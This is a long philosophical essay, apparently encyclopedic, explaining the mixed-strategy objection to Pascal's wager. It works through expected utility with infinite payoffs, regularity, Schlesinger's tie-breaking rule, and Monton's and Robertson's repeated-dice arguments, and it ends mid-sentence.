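# The mixed-strategy objection to Pascal's wager

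## Pascal's wager as a decision problem

Pascal's wager is an argument for taking up belief in God that offers no evidence that God exists. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal set it out in the notes that became his *Pensées*. He held that people who cannot settle whether God exists still have to bet on it. The stake is finite, and the prize for betting on God and being right is infinite, so any chance of winning, however small, makes the bet worth taking.

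Philosophers who raise the mixed-strategy objection grant Pascal all of this but deny that his conclusion follows. Someone who tosses a coin and takes up the religious life only if it lands heads also has a chance of the infinite prize. Half of an infinite value is still infinite, so by Pascal's standard the coin toss is worth as much as the religious life. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made versions of this point in the 1980s, and Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, developed them into a sustained case against the argument.

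### The fragment and the bet

Pascal never finished the *Pensées*. Its editors compiled it from the papers he left, and it came out in Paris in 1670, eight years after his death. According to a history of the text on the French literary site Fabula, they did not print the papers as they found them, although their preface claimed they had. The wager takes up a few pages under the heading "Infinite—nothing". English-language philosophers usually cite it as fragment 233, its number in Léon Brunschvicg's 1897 edition. It is number 418 in Louis Lafuma's edition and 680 in Philippe Sellier's, according to the notes to a German translation, *Das Fragment ‘Infini rien’*.

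Pascal's manuscript is full of erasures and afterthoughts, so readers have to decide where one argument stops and the next begins. Hájek identifies three in *Pascal's Wager*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The first is that a bet on God cannot go wrong: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." An imagined opponent answers that he may be wagering too much, presumably because a life of devotion means giving something up if there is no God. Pascal's second argument replies to this by supposing that the chances are even and the stake is one life. A gambler might then play for a prize of two lives, and would be foolish not to play for three. But the prize is an eternity of happiness, which leads Pascal to the third argument. With a prize that large, the chances need not be even, and he needs only "a chance of gain against a finite number of chances of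 loss". Philosophers usually mean this third argument when they refer to "Pascal's wager", and it is the only one of the three that the mixed-strategy objection concerns.

Pascal tells his opponent, "You must wager. It is not optional", so a person who puts the question aside has in effect bet against God. The opponent protests that he is "so made that I cannot believe". Pascal advises him to start as earlier converts did, by acting as believers act, taking the holy water and having masses said, and to let belief follow.

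For this reason Hájek uses "wagering for God" to mean resolving to believe in God and living in the way that fosters belief, until death. Wagering against God means not doing so. Pascal did not think that God would give an infinite reward to someone who wagered for him only briefly or intermittently. At any given moment, an agent decides whether to embark on that course of life. An agent who declines today may still embark on it later, and Hájek presumes that Pascal would promise the latecomer the same infinite reward, provided that the resolve then lasts until death. This possibility of wagering for God later matters a good deal to the mixed-strategy objection.

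### Expected utility

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent, and the columns are the possible states of the world. Each cell holds a utility, a number for how much the agent values the outcome of that act in that state. The agent also assigns each state a probability, which is their own degree of confidence in it, so two people can face the same table and reach different answers without either making a mistake. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by the agent's probability for the corresponding state.

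Hájek and Jackson illustrate the method with a small bet in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. If a fair coin lands heads, the bettor receives $10; if it lands tails, the bettor pays $1. For someone who values every dollar alike, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5, and declining it has an expected utility of 0. The standard rule is to perform the act with the highest expected utility, so this person should take the bet. If heads paid only $1, both acts would have an expected utility of 0, and either choice would be rational because the rule does not rank one tied act above another.

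Pascal himself expressed this rule in gambling terms. He wrote that a gambler's uncertain gain is proportioned to the certain stake "according to the proportion of the chances of gain and loss". Hájek turns the remark into algebra in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*. Suppose a ticket pays W if an event with probability P happens and nothing otherwise. At a fair price C, the ratio of the stake C to the net gain W − C equals the ratio of P to 1 − P. Solving for C gives C = P × W, which is the ticket's expected utility. The coin bet above amounts to paying $1 for a ticket that returns $11 on heads. The ticket's fair price is $5.50, so a bettor who buys it for $1 has an expected gain of $4.50, as before.

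### The argument in three premises

Hájek reconstructs the wager from three premises:

1. Rationality requires an agent to give God's existence a positive probability, p.
2. The utilities of the possible outcomes are those in the table below, where f1, f2 and f3 are finite.
3. Rationality requires an agent to perform the act of maximum expected utility, when there is one.

The conclusion is that rationality requires the agent to wager for God.

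| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **Wager for God** | ∞ | f2 |
| **Wager against God** | f1 | f3 |

The ∞ stands for salvation, which Pascal called "an infinity of an infinitely happy life". If God does not exist, an agent who wagers for God receives f2, and one who wagers against God receives f3. Both are finite because, in Pascal's words, "what you stake is finite". The text is less clear about f1, the payoff for wagering against a God who exists. Some readers take it to be damnation and give it a value of −∞. Hájek keeps it finite, because Pascal says that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than his mercy towards the elect.

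Premise 1 requires much less than even odds. The philosopher Ian Hacking called Pascal's assumption that the chance of God's existence is one half "a monstrous premiss" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but the general argument does not need it. Pascal excludes only the case in which there are infinitely many chances of loss against the chance of gain. Hájek interprets this as excluding infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number.

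Some decision theorists doubt that a utility can be infinite at all. If it can, the calculation needs rules for a value that is not a real number. Hájek adds a single element, ∞, to the real numbers and extends addition and multiplication to it:

- ∞ + r = ∞, for every real number r
- ∞ × r = ∞, for every real number r greater than 0

The expected utilities of the two acts are then:

- Wager for God: (∞ × p) + (f2 × (1 − p)) = ∞
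- Wager against God: (f1 × p) + (f3 × (1 − p)), which is finite

Infinity exceeds every finite number, so by premise 3 the agent should wager for God. The sums treat God's existence as independent of what the agent does, but the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption. God might, for example, help people to wager for him, so that his existence is more probable given that someone does so. As Hájek points out, the first sum is still infinite for any positive, finite probability, and the second is still finite.

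Hájek names two properties of ∞ that matter throughout the dispute. A utility is *reflexive under multiplication* if multiplying it by a positive, finite probability leaves it unchanged. This property lets Pascal give the near-atheist and the waverer the same argument, because p drops out of the expected-utility sum for both.

A utility is *reflexive under addition* if adding a positive finite amount to it leaves it unchanged. Pascal himself states this property in the opening lines of the fragment: "Unity joined to infinity adds nothing to it". Hájek argues that the property mattered to Pascal for religious as well as mathematical reasons. If the winner of the bet gains everything, nothing could be better than salvation, so a utility that grew with the addition of one more unit would misrepresent salvation.

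### A worked example

Consider an agent who thinks there is one chance in a hundred that God exists, and who would regard a life of masses and self-denial as a real loss if there were no God. Let p = 0.01, f1 = 0, f2 = −10 and f3 = 10. These figures are harder on Pascal than he would have accepted, since he ends the fragment by promising that the convert will "gain in this life" too. The expected utilities are:

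- Wager against God: (0 × 0.01) + (10 × 0.99) = 9.9
- Wager for God: (∞ × 0.01) + (−10 × 0.99) = ∞

If the agent is far more sceptical, with p at one in a million, the expected value of wagering against God rises slightly, to 9.99999, but the expected value of wagering for God is still ∞.

If the prize were finite, the right choice would depend on p. Suppose salvation were worth 10,000. For an agent who gives God one chance in a hundred, wagering for God would have an expected utility of 90.1, more than the 9.9 from wagering against. For an agent who gives God one chance in a million, it would be about −9.99, and that agent should decline. With the infinite prize in the table, wagering for God is better at every positive real value of p, so the agent does not need to know the exact value.

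### Validity and mixed strategies

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls a valid argument with true premises sound. Three familiar objections to the wager don't concern its validity. The existence of rival gods is an objection to the decision table, a probability of zero for God contradicts premise 1, and worries about the ethics of belief concern the further step from what is rational to what a person should do. Several of the wager's critics explicitly conceded that it is valid.

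Whether the argument is valid depends on what else the agent could do. The rows of a decision table are *pure strategies*, acts that the agent can choose outright. An agent can also adopt a *mixed strategy* and let a chance event, such as a coin toss, decide which of the listed acts to perform. Hájek argues that critics may consider mixed strategies even though Pascal's table has no row for tossing a coin, because doing so is ordinary practice in decision theory. Once a table lists the pure strategies and their payoffs, it also determines which mixed strategies are available and what each is worth. Nobody could add them all as extra rows, because there are uncountably many. Hájek allows that a reader might prefer to say that premise 2 is false because Pascal's table is incomplete, but the argument would be unsound either way.

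To value a mixed strategy, the agent multiplies the expected utility of each pure strategy by the probability that the chance event selects that strategy, and adds the results. When every payoff is finite, mixing the best available act with a worse one lowers expected utility. Suppose the bettor from the earlier example tosses a second fair coin to decide whether to take the $10 bet. That strategy is worth (0.5 × 4.5) + (0.5 × 0) = 2.25, half as much as taking the bet.

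## The objection: a gamble on belief is worth as much as belief

When the prize is infinite, an agent who leaves the choice between wagering for God and wagering against God to chance has the same expected utility as one who wagers for God outright. Critics of the wager therefore argue that someone who tosses a coin over whether to wager for God does as well as someone who simply wagers for God. They then argue that someone who ignores the question and goes to lunch does equally well. This second claim needs more assumptions and is easier to resist.

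### Coins, dice and lottery tickets

Take the agent from the worked example, who gives God one chance in a hundred and for whom wagering against God is worth 9.9. Suppose this agent tosses a fair coin, having resolved to wager for God on heads and against God on tails. The expected utility of this strategy is:

(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × 9.9) = ∞ + 4.95 = ∞

The agent's chance of salvation has fallen from one in a hundred to one in two hundred, but the expected utility is unchanged. Hájek repeats the calculation for an agent who wagers for God only if a die lands on six. Hájek and Jackson do the same for an agent who wagers for God only if ticket number one wins a million-ticket lottery. In the running example, the lottery player's chance of salvation is one in a hundred million, but the expected utility is still infinite.

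The table below compares these strategies. Its last column replaces the infinite prize with the finite prize of 10,000 from the earlier example.

| Strategy | Probability of wagering for God (q) | Expected utility, infinite prize | Expected utility, prize of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God outright | 1 | ∞ | 90.1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | ∞ | 50 |
| Roll a die | 1/6 | ∞ | about 23.3 |
| Enter the lottery | 1/1,000,000 | ∞ | about 9.9001 |
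| Wager against God outright | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

With the finite prize, every reduction in q costs the agent something, and wagering for God outright is the best strategy. With the infinite prize, nothing changes until q reaches zero. In general, for any positive real value of q, the expected utility is:

q × [(∞ × p) + (f2 × (1 − p))] + (1 − q) × [(f1 × p) + (f3 × (1 − p))] = ∞

The first bracket is the expected utility of wagering for God, which is infinite, and the second is the expected utility of wagering against God, which is finite. Multiplying ∞ by any positive probability still gives ∞, so q drops out of the result, just as p did in Pascal's own argument. As long as salvation is worth ∞, Pascal cannot make the size of p irrelevant without also making the size of q irrelevant.

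Many strategies now have the maximum expected utility, and premise 3 gives no reason to prefer one over another. Wagering for God is therefore still a rational choice on Pascal's premises, but his conclusion that rationality requires it doesn't follow.

Jeffrey made the point without coins in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), where he imagined an agent choosing between a .99 chance of heaven and a .01 chance. In a passage that Hájek quotes, Jeffrey thought the agent clearly "would and should strongly prefer" the .99 chance. Yet Bayesian decision theory, in which agents maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, ranks the two acts equally, since .99 × ∞ = .01 × ∞ = ∞. Jeffrey was discussing infinite utility in general, a notion he distrusted, and he placed Pascal's wager outside the scope of the theory.

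Duff applied the point to the wager itself in a three-page paper, *Pascal's Wager and Infinite Utilities* (1986). Monton's *Mixed Strategies Can’t Evade Pascal’s Wager* (2011) credits Duff with noticing that strategies other than believing in God have the same infinite expected utility. Hájek generalised the point to all mixed strategies and argued that it made the wager invalid. Critics including J. L. Mackie, Nicholas Rescher and Hacking had accepted the wager as valid.

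### Every act as a gamble

Duff extended the argument beyond dice. He wrote that "no course of action can make it absolutely certain" that he will not come to believe in God, and inferred that every course of action has an infinite expected value. Graham Oppy restates the point in *Pascal’s Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, where he says that whatever someone does now might begin a chain of actions that ends in belief. Hájek's examples include going for a beer instead of thinking about the wager, and even practising devil worship to avoid wagering for God, because the effort might fail.

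Suppose that the agent in the running example declines to wager for God today, but thinks there is one chance in a thousand of taking up the religious life later and keeping to it until death. The expected utility of declining is:

(0.001 × ∞) + (0.999 × 9.9) = ∞

In Pascal's table, wagering against God has a finite value because the table treats the refusal as final. If a late convert receives the full reward, as Hájek presumes Pascal would say, then a refusal that might not last has infinite expected utility, even if the agent has not tossed a coin or adopted any strategy.

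Wagering for God is uncertain too. In Paul Bartha's *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* (2007), the wagerer takes steps in the hope that they will lead to full belief. Such steps can fail. An unbeliever who starts going to mass is therefore gambling on belief, presumably at better odds than one who stays home, and the choice between the two resembles Jeffrey's choice between a .99 and a .01 chance of heaven. Monton defends the wager against coin tosses and dice, but he concedes that his defence does not help here. If people have some chance of coming to believe without trying, he says, an ordinary life of atheism or agnosticism arguably already has infinite expected utility.

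Hájek agrees with almost all of Duff's argument but corrects one point. Duff wrote about what is certain and about "the probability" of coming to believe as though these were the same for everyone. But expected utility depends on the agent's own probabilities, and some people may be completely sure that they will never wager for God. For them q is zero, so under the usual convention that ∞ × 0 = 0, their refusal has a finite value and does not tie with wagering for God. To show that all acts tie for every rational agent, Hájek needs a reason to think that such certainty is irrational.

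### Regularity

He finds one in a principle called regularity. An agent's probabilities are regular if they assign 0 only to contradictions and 1 only to logical truths. Going for a beer and later wagering for God involves no contradiction, so a regular agent must give this sequence a positive probability. The same is true of any other act followed by wagering for God.

Many philosophers have thought that rationality requires regularity. One reason is that, on the standard rules for revising probabilities, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so an agent who gives a hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it is true. Hájek also cites a betting argument by Abner Shimony, who showed that people with irregular probabilities will accept bets on which they might lose and cannot win. For instance, an atheist who gives no chance to ever wagering for God should be indifferent to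 a bet that costs $100 if they do so and pays nothing if they don't, because the bet's expected value is zero by their own probabilities.

If God's existence is not a contradiction, Pascal's defenders can themselves use regularity to support premise 1, for which Pascal gave no argument. But if they use it against the strict atheist, they must also apply it to people who are sure they will never convert, and this supports Duff's conclusion that every act has infinite expected utility.

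The case against regularity comes from situations with uncountably many possibilities. Hájek and Jackson give the example of a radium atom that might decay at any instant. The atom could decay at exactly noon, but the probability that it will is 0, because standard probability theory cannot give every instant a positive real probability. Some authors try to save regularity by giving each such possibility an infinitesimal probability.

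This rescue would not help Duff much. The rule that ∞ × r = ∞ covers only positive real numbers. Oppy's *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (2018) considers a number system that contains both ∞ and an infinitesimal, and leaves their product undefined. In such a system, an agent whose probability of ever wagering for God was infinitesimal would satisfy regularity, but that probability would not give going for a beer infinite expected utility. The argument therefore needs q to be a positive real number, which regularity alone does not guarantee.

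Hájek calls the appeal to regularity "overkill". He needs only agents who give some positive probability to ending up wagering for God, for whatever reason. Most unbelievers probably should give it some, because people who never expected to become religious have done so. Conversion is in this way not like decay at an exact instant. Pascal can hardly disagree, since he tells his opponent that others who could not believe have been cured of their unbelief. Without regularity, though, the conclusion covers only agents who give wagering for God a positive probability, not every rational agent.

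The coin argument still applies to someone who rejects regularity and insists that their own q is zero. A fair coin lands heads with probability one half, so an agent who intends to abide by the toss has a positive q. The coin toss alone shows that wagering for God is not the only act with maximum expected utility.

Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's premises still rule out wagering against God outright, because doing so has only finite expected utility. In the running example it is worth 9.9, while tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God has infinite expected utility. The premises therefore forbid only those acts that the agent is certain will not end in wagering for God, and they forbid nothing to an agent who is never certain of this.

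### An invalid argument or an incomplete table

Hájek holds that the argument is invalid because an agent who can choose the pure strategies in Pascal's table can also choose mixtures of them. Oppy instead objects that the table falsely gives the agent just two acts to consider, since many different acts, including tossing a coin, fall under "fail to wager for God". Once the table includes these other acts, it no longer supports the conclusion that the agent must wager for God.

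The argument is unsound on either diagnosis, but a defender of Pascal might respond differently to each. If the only fault is a missing row, the defender could try stipulating that the agent has exactly two options. The conclusion then follows, because ∞ is greater than 9.9. But if mixed strategies are automatically available to anyone who can randomize, the defender cannot stipulate this for an agent who has a coin to toss.

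Hájek's diagnosis seems right for the coin toss, because an agent who can perform either of two acts can normally decide between them by tossing a coin. It fits the beer less well, because the drinker has not used a chance device to decide, and the mixture consists only of the drinker's uncertainty about the future. The fault there seems to lie in premise 2, because the finite payoff f1 is correct only if the agent never goes on to wager for God. Hájek treats a related complication, that a convert might later lose their resolve, as an objection to premise 2.

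In *The (In)validity of Pascal's Wager* (2018), Hájek extends the charge of invalidity to all three arguments that Hacking found in Pascal's text.

### When every act ties

If every act has infinite expected utility, the consequences extend well beyond religion. The $10 coin bet was worth 4.5 to take and 0 to decline. But if the bettor accepts Pascal's premises and thinks they might end up wagering for God whether or not they take the bet, both options have an expected utility of ∞. The extra 4.5 makes no difference because ∞ is reflexive under addition (∞ + 4.5 = ∞). Expected utility theory can therefore no longer recommend taking the bet, even though it is very favourable.

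Hájek concludes that all practical reasoning would be useless. Since it plainly isn't, he treats the result as a *reductio ad absurdum*. The agent could still choose arbitrarily, as Buridan's ass should have done instead of starving between two equally good bales of hay. But Pascal did not advise people to choose arbitrarily, so according to Hájek, someone who happened to wager for God in this way would still not be following Pascal's advice.

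Hájek and Jackson describe a later version of the argument, in which the agent is still deliberating about whether to wager for God. Agents who think they might do it already have infinite expected utility, so they could simply keep deliberating. Wolfgang Spohn, Isaac Levi and others hold that people cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own options while choosing among them. If so, the deliberator's expected utility is undefined and no longer equals that of wagering for God. Hájek rejects that view and argues that it would not save Pascal's argument anyway. Infinity is not greater than an undefined quantity, so wagering for God would still not have the maximum expected utility.

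Duff and Hájek draw different conclusions from the tie. Duff wrote that it might look like a *reductio* of the wager and, more particularly, might suggest that there is "something wrong with trying to capture infinity with probability". Hájek thinks Duff gives up too early. In his view the *reductio* applies to decision theory with this particular ∞, and he later looked for other ways to represent the value of salvation that would not produce ties.

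Oppy is closer to Duff. He suggests that opponents of the wager do better to exclude infinite utilities from decision theory than to add a special tie-breaking rule, because infinite values cause paradoxes elsewhere. One arises in the St Petersburg game, which has an infinite expected payoff, though Hájek and Jackson estimate that most people would pay no more than $20 to play it.

The tie shows that something goes wrong when an agent combines ∞ with the rule of maximising expected utility. It does not settle which of these morals is correct, because either the number or the rule could be at fault. Jeffrey's example is better evidence of the problem than the beer because it does not depend on anyone's chance of an unplanned conversion. Anyone who would choose the .99 chance of heaven over the .01 chance already thinks that some gambles on an infinite prize are better than others, but the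 calculation with ∞ cannot rank them.

### Pascal's Revenge

Hájek argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this problem, which he calls "Pascal's Revenge" when it is turned on Pascal's critics, can also arise for those who reject his premises.

Suppose that a critic thinks Pascal's premises are almost certainly false, and gives only one chance in a billion that their decision problem is as he described it. The critic is choosing between eating lunch, worth 5 if Pascal is wrong, and touching a hot stove, worth −50 if he is wrong. If he is right, both acts have infinite expected utility, because either might be followed by wagering for God. The critic's expected utilities are therefore:

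- Eat lunch: (0.000000001 × ∞) + (0.999999999 × 5) = ∞
- Touch the stove: (0.000000001 × ∞) + (0.999999999 × −50) = ∞

The critic doubts nearly everything that Pascal assumed and still has no reason, as far as expected utility goes, to prefer lunch.

The calculation can also fail. Suppose that, whichever act they choose, the critic gives some positive probability to an infinite loss, such as eternal damnation, as well as to an infinite gain. Each expected utility then contains both ∞ and −∞, and ∞ − ∞ is undefined. It cannot equal any real number c, because ∞ + 1 = ∞, and so c + 1 would have to equal c. The acts do not even tie, because they have no expected utilities to compare, and the critic cannot use the theory to choose between them.

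Giving Pascal's premises a probability of zero would avoid both results, but regularity allows this only if the premises are contradictory. Some critics think that infinite utility makes no sense. They would have to be certain of this to assign zero, since any positive probability that they are mistaken brings the infinite term back.

Hájek's setup has a weakness. He multiplies ∞ by the probability that all of Pascal's premises are true, and one of those premises is the rule of maximising expected utility. Someone who doubts the rule has less reason to trust a calculation that applies it. But critics who accept the rule and doubt only the payoffs will still calculate the same tie if they give an infinite reward some positive real probability and think that any act might lead to it.

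## Replies that keep the infinite utility

Some defenders of the wager try to break the tie while keeping the value of salvation infinite. One reply adds the rule that, among acts with infinite expected utility, one should choose the act most likely to bring salvation. Without adding a rule, Monton argues that anyone who lets a gamble decide whether to believe, and loses, will have to gamble again, and so might as well believe at once.

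### The most probable route to the prize

George Schlesinger proposed the rule in 1994. In the running example, wagering for God outright gives the agent one chance in 100 of salvation. Tossing a coin gives one chance in 200, and rolling a die gives one in 600. All three have infinite expected utility, so the rule selects the first, which gives the highest chance of salvation. It also excludes going for a beer. If the drinker has one chance in a thousand of later wagering for God, the chance of salvation is one in 100,000.

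Joshua Golding's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes alongside Schlesinger's, is broader. Schlesinger's rule breaks ties after the agent has calculated expected utilities. Golding tells the agent to maximise the probability of an infinite value whenever one is at stake, regardless of the finite values, so in those cases the agent need not calculate expected utility.

The case for the rule rests on choices where hardly anyone would be indifferent. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, describe two heavens that offer the same happiness at every moment for eternity. Picking the first gives an agent a 0.000001 chance of getting in, and picking the second gives a 0.999999 chance. Anyone who misses out is annihilated. Hájek and Jackson use the same case with chances of 0.1 and 0.9. Both gambles are worth ∞, yet the agent should clearly take the 0.9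 chance. They add that probability ought to matter more when the prize is infinite than when it is finite, because so much more is at stake.

Amanda Askell gives a similar example in her blog post *Common objections to Pascal's wager*. At the gates of heaven, St Peter offers a choice of two doors. Door A leads to heaven, while door B has a one-in-a-billion chance of leading there and otherwise leads to annihilation. Askell argues that people who prefer door A should, for the same reason, prefer wagering for God now to rolling a die or drinking a beer.

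Jeffrey had used almost the same choice to cast doubt on infinite utilities. Jackson and Rogers use it to defend the wager, and conclude that the mixed-strategy objection is a "structural, but not substantive" problem. The example supports both uses but doesn't show which rule would get every such case right.

In another of Jackson and Rogers's examples, an agent can choose between a 0.5 chance of an eternity of moderate happiness and a 0.49 chance of an eternity of ecstasy. Schlesinger's rule selects moderate happiness, although most people would surely give up one percentage point for ecstasy. This problem does not arise in Pascal's table, which contains only one infinite prize, but it makes the rule look like a rough substitute for a better theory.

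### Is the rule ad hoc?

Roy Sorensen objected that Schlesinger's principle is ad hoc. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this could mean that the principle lacks the foundational support that expected utility has. That support comes largely from theorems showing that agents whose preferences satisfy certain axioms rank their options as if by expected utility. Schlesinger had no comparable argument for his principle, although Bartha later supplied one by replacing expected utilities with ratios.

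But the critics' own calculation has the same weakness. One of the usual axioms, continuity, excludes infinite utilities. Hájek and Jackson explain it with a dial that controls the probability of getting the best of three options rather than the worst. Continuity requires that at some setting, the gamble is exactly as good as the middle option. If the options are salvation, $1 and nothing, and salvation is worth ∞, the agent prefers the gamble to the dollar at every positive probability of salvation, but prefers the dollar at zero. The gamble is never exactly as good as $1, so continuity fails.

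The standard theorems therefore don't support the claim that half the chance of salvation is worth as much as the full chance. Anyone who rejects the tie-breaking rule because it lacks foundations has the same reason to distrust the calculation that produced the tie.

Hájek objects that Pascal never appeals to the rule, so adding it as a fourth premise produces a new argument and leaves the original invalid. This objection does not depend on whether the rule is a good one. Hájek finds the rule plausible at first sight and says that Pascal might have done well to adopt it. His objection seems right about Pascal's argument, but it is less help to an unbeliever who accepts the rule and wants to know what to do. Jackson and Rogers say that they are not trying to settle what Pascal meant.

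### What the rule would require

A more practical difficulty is identifying the act with the highest q. Hájek and Jackson ask whether it is trying to wager for God, intending to do so, or something else, and note that none of these was an option in the original argument. The answer would be obvious if an agent could choose to wager for God and be certain of keeping to it, because q would then be 1, but most unbelievers are not in that position.

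Suppose an unbeliever thinks that a year in a monastery has a 0.4 chance of ending in lasting belief, and that carrying on as before has a 0.001 chance. Jackson and Rogers would multiply each chance by the unbeliever's probability that the religion is true. If that probability is 0.01, the monastery gives a 0.004 chance of salvation. Tossing a coin to decide between the monastery and carrying on as before gives about 0.002, so the gamble still ranks below choosing the monastery outright.

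But the rule now recommends the monastery, no matter what a person gives up to spend a year there. And if two years would work better than one, three better than two, and so on, there may be no best act to recommend.

The rule also affects decisions that have nothing to do with religion. Under it, someone offered the $10 coin bet should decline if they suspect that taking it would make a later conversion even slightly less likely. Askell accepts this consequence in *Common objections to Pascal's wager*, where she says that we should choose between acts of infinite utility by probability, regardless of finite considerations. For Jackson and Rogers too, finite consequences matter only when the infinite ones balance. The rule makes practical reasoning possible again, but money, comfort and health count only when two acts are equally likely to win the prize.

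### Tossing again

Monton tries to answer the objection without a new rule. Suppose an atheist resolves to roll a die and believe in God if it lands on one, but otherwise remain an atheist. Before the roll, this strategy has infinite expected utility. If the die lands on four, the atheist faces the same decision again. Monton argues that since rolling was rational the first time, it is rational again, and will remain so until the die lands on one.

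With a six-sided die, the chance of still not believing after n rolls is (5/6)^n, which is about 0.16 after ten rolls and 0.0001 after fifty. A die with more sides makes the process slower, but the probability of eventually rolling a one is still 1 as long as the number of sides is finite and stays the same.

Real people roll slowly, so they may never have to believe. Someone who enters a million-ticket lottery every week for fifty years, and will believe only on winning, has about a 0.26 per cent chance of ever having to believe. Monton replies that the rolls could in principle be completed in any length of time, however short, since any interval contains infinitely many instants. Even people who can't roll that fast can see that the process would end in belief, so he thinks they should skip the rolling and believe now.

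Hájek had anticipated part of this argument in an endnote, where he asks what happens if the coin lands the wrong way. He gives two reasons for denying that the agent should then wager for God outright. First, a good strategy need not have the best outcome. Fire insurance, for example, is a good buy even if the house never burns down. Second, and more important in his view, the agent's expectation is still infinite by Pascal's standards, whatever the agent does next.

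Monton thinks the second reason is mistaken, and compares the toss to a lottery ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $500. The ticket has an expected value of $50 before the draw, but is worth nothing once it has lost. Similarly, he says, the agent has to recalculate after a losing toss, and the strategy no longer has infinite expected utility.

Hájek and Monton are describing different agents. Suppose the agent in the running example has tossed tails and now declines to wager for God. If they still see some chance of wagering for God later, their expected utility is infinite, as it is for anyone whose refusal might not last. It is finite, at 9.9, only if they see no such chance. Hájek's claim is true in the first case and Monton's in the second.

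The ticket example shows that a losing gamble has lost its value, but not that the gambler has no other prospects of value. A loser who was going to get another free ticket the following week could still expect $50. Monton's atheist is in much the same position, since the argument assumes that they can roll again. As long as they expect to, their prospects remain infinite.

### Does it follow that one should believe now?

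After a losing roll, the agent can believe, roll again or give up for good. Giving up for good has finite expected utility, so premise 3 forbids it. Believing and rolling again each have infinite expected utility, so the premise allows either. The same is true after every later losing roll. Pascal's premises therefore require the agent to keep some chance of believing, but never to stop rolling and believe.

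To fill this gap, Monton says that people who fully expect to end up believing should believe at once. That does not follow in general. Being certain to retire one day doesn't by itself give an employee a reason to retire today. The inference is more plausible if the whole series of rolls takes a second, because then there is nothing worth waiting for. But an agent who rolls once a year also has infinite expected utility, so the premises don't require anyone to hurry.

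Someone who rolls slowly may die before a one comes up, which is a reason to hurry. But this reason depends on preferring a higher probability of salvation to a lower one, even though both give the same infinite expected utility. A defender who uses it is relying on Schlesinger's rule again.

### Dice with more and more sides

Robertson replied to Monton in 2012 that some agents could go on rolling forever and never come to believe. In the strategy described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent rolls a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one, and so on, with (n + 1)² sides on the nth roll. The agent comes to believe if any roll is a one. Each roll has a positive chance of producing a one and so has infinite expected utility.

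The chance of avoiding a one on the nth roll is:

1 − 1/(n + 1)² = [n/(n + 1)] × [(n + 2)/(n + 1)]

To find the chance of avoiding a one on all of the first N rolls, multiply these terms together. The first fractions are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves 1/(N + 1). The second fractions are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on, and they reduce to (N + 2)/2. The result is:

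(N + 2) / (2 × (N + 1))

As N grows, this approaches 1/2. The table compares Robertson's dice with an ordinary one.

| Number of rolls | Chance of still not believing, six-sided die | Chance of still not believing, Robertson's dice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.694 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.162 | 0.545 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.510 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent who wants better odds of remaining an atheist can start later in the series. If they start with the ninety-ninth die, which has 10,000 sides, they have a 99 per cent chance of never rolling a one. They gamble on belief again after every loss, as Monton says they should, but have no reason to expect that they will end up believing.

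### Uncountably many rolls

Kenny Easwaran and Monton answered Robertson later in 2012. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their reply starts by noting that an idealised agent could finish Robertson's whole series of rolls within a minute, if the first roll took half a minute and each later roll took half as long as the one before. An agent who had still not rolled a one would then face the original decision again and, by Monton's reasoning, should roll again.

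Robertson's rolls are countable, meaning they can be listed as first, second, third and so on. The instants in a minute are uncountable, because no such list could include them all. Easwaran and Monton proved that an agent who gambles on belief at uncountably many times, with a positive chance of success each time, will with probability 1 come to believe. They assume that an agent who has wagered for God does not later reverse that decision.

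If the rolls are independent, this follows from a counting argument. One can sort the rolls into groups by their chance of producing a one: at least 1/2, at least 1/3 but less than 1/2, at least 1/4 but less than 1/3, and so on. Every roll belongs to some group, and there are countably many groups. If each group contained only finitely many rolls, one could list every roll by going through the groups in order, but uncountably many rolls cannot be listed. So some group contains infinitely many rolls, each with a chance of at least 1/k for some fixed k. The chance that m of these rolls all fail to produce a one is at most (1 − 1/k)^m, which approaches zero as m grows.

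Robertson's series avoids this result because the chances shrink so quickly. Only nine of his dice have at least a 1/100 chance of rolling a one, and only ninety-nine have at least a 1/10,000 chance.

Easwaran and Monton concede that nobody could physically roll a die uncountably many times, but they maintain that people should act as an idealised version of themselves would eventually act, and so should wager for God outright. The idealisation gives weak support for this conclusion. The idealised agent believes because a die finally landed on one, whereas the weekly lottery player will probably never win. Even an agent who could roll at every instant would not have to. After finishing Robertson's series, they could wait until the next morning and roll once, and their expected utility would be infinite in the meantime.

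Emil Badici argued in 2019 that the reply fails because its assumptions are even more questionable than those behind the original objection. He also pointed out that deciding once to roll Robertson's dice is equivalent to tossing a single fair coin, since either way the probability of belief is one half.

Monton's argument needs an agent who is free to choose again after losing, so it does not apply to a "one-time decision." An agent who could bind themselves irrevocably to the result of one coin toss would have no second decision to make. After tails, their expected utility would be 9.9 and they would probably regret the toss. But when they chose it, the toss had the same expected utility as wagering for God outright, and the argument from repeated rolling does not break that tie.

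### Believing in fifty years

Monton himself points out a strategy that his argument cannot answer. An atheist could decide now to remain one for fifty years and then believe in God. There is a good chance that they will die first, but any positive chance of surviving and carrying out the plan is enough. If the agent in the running example puts that chance at 0.3, the plan is worth:

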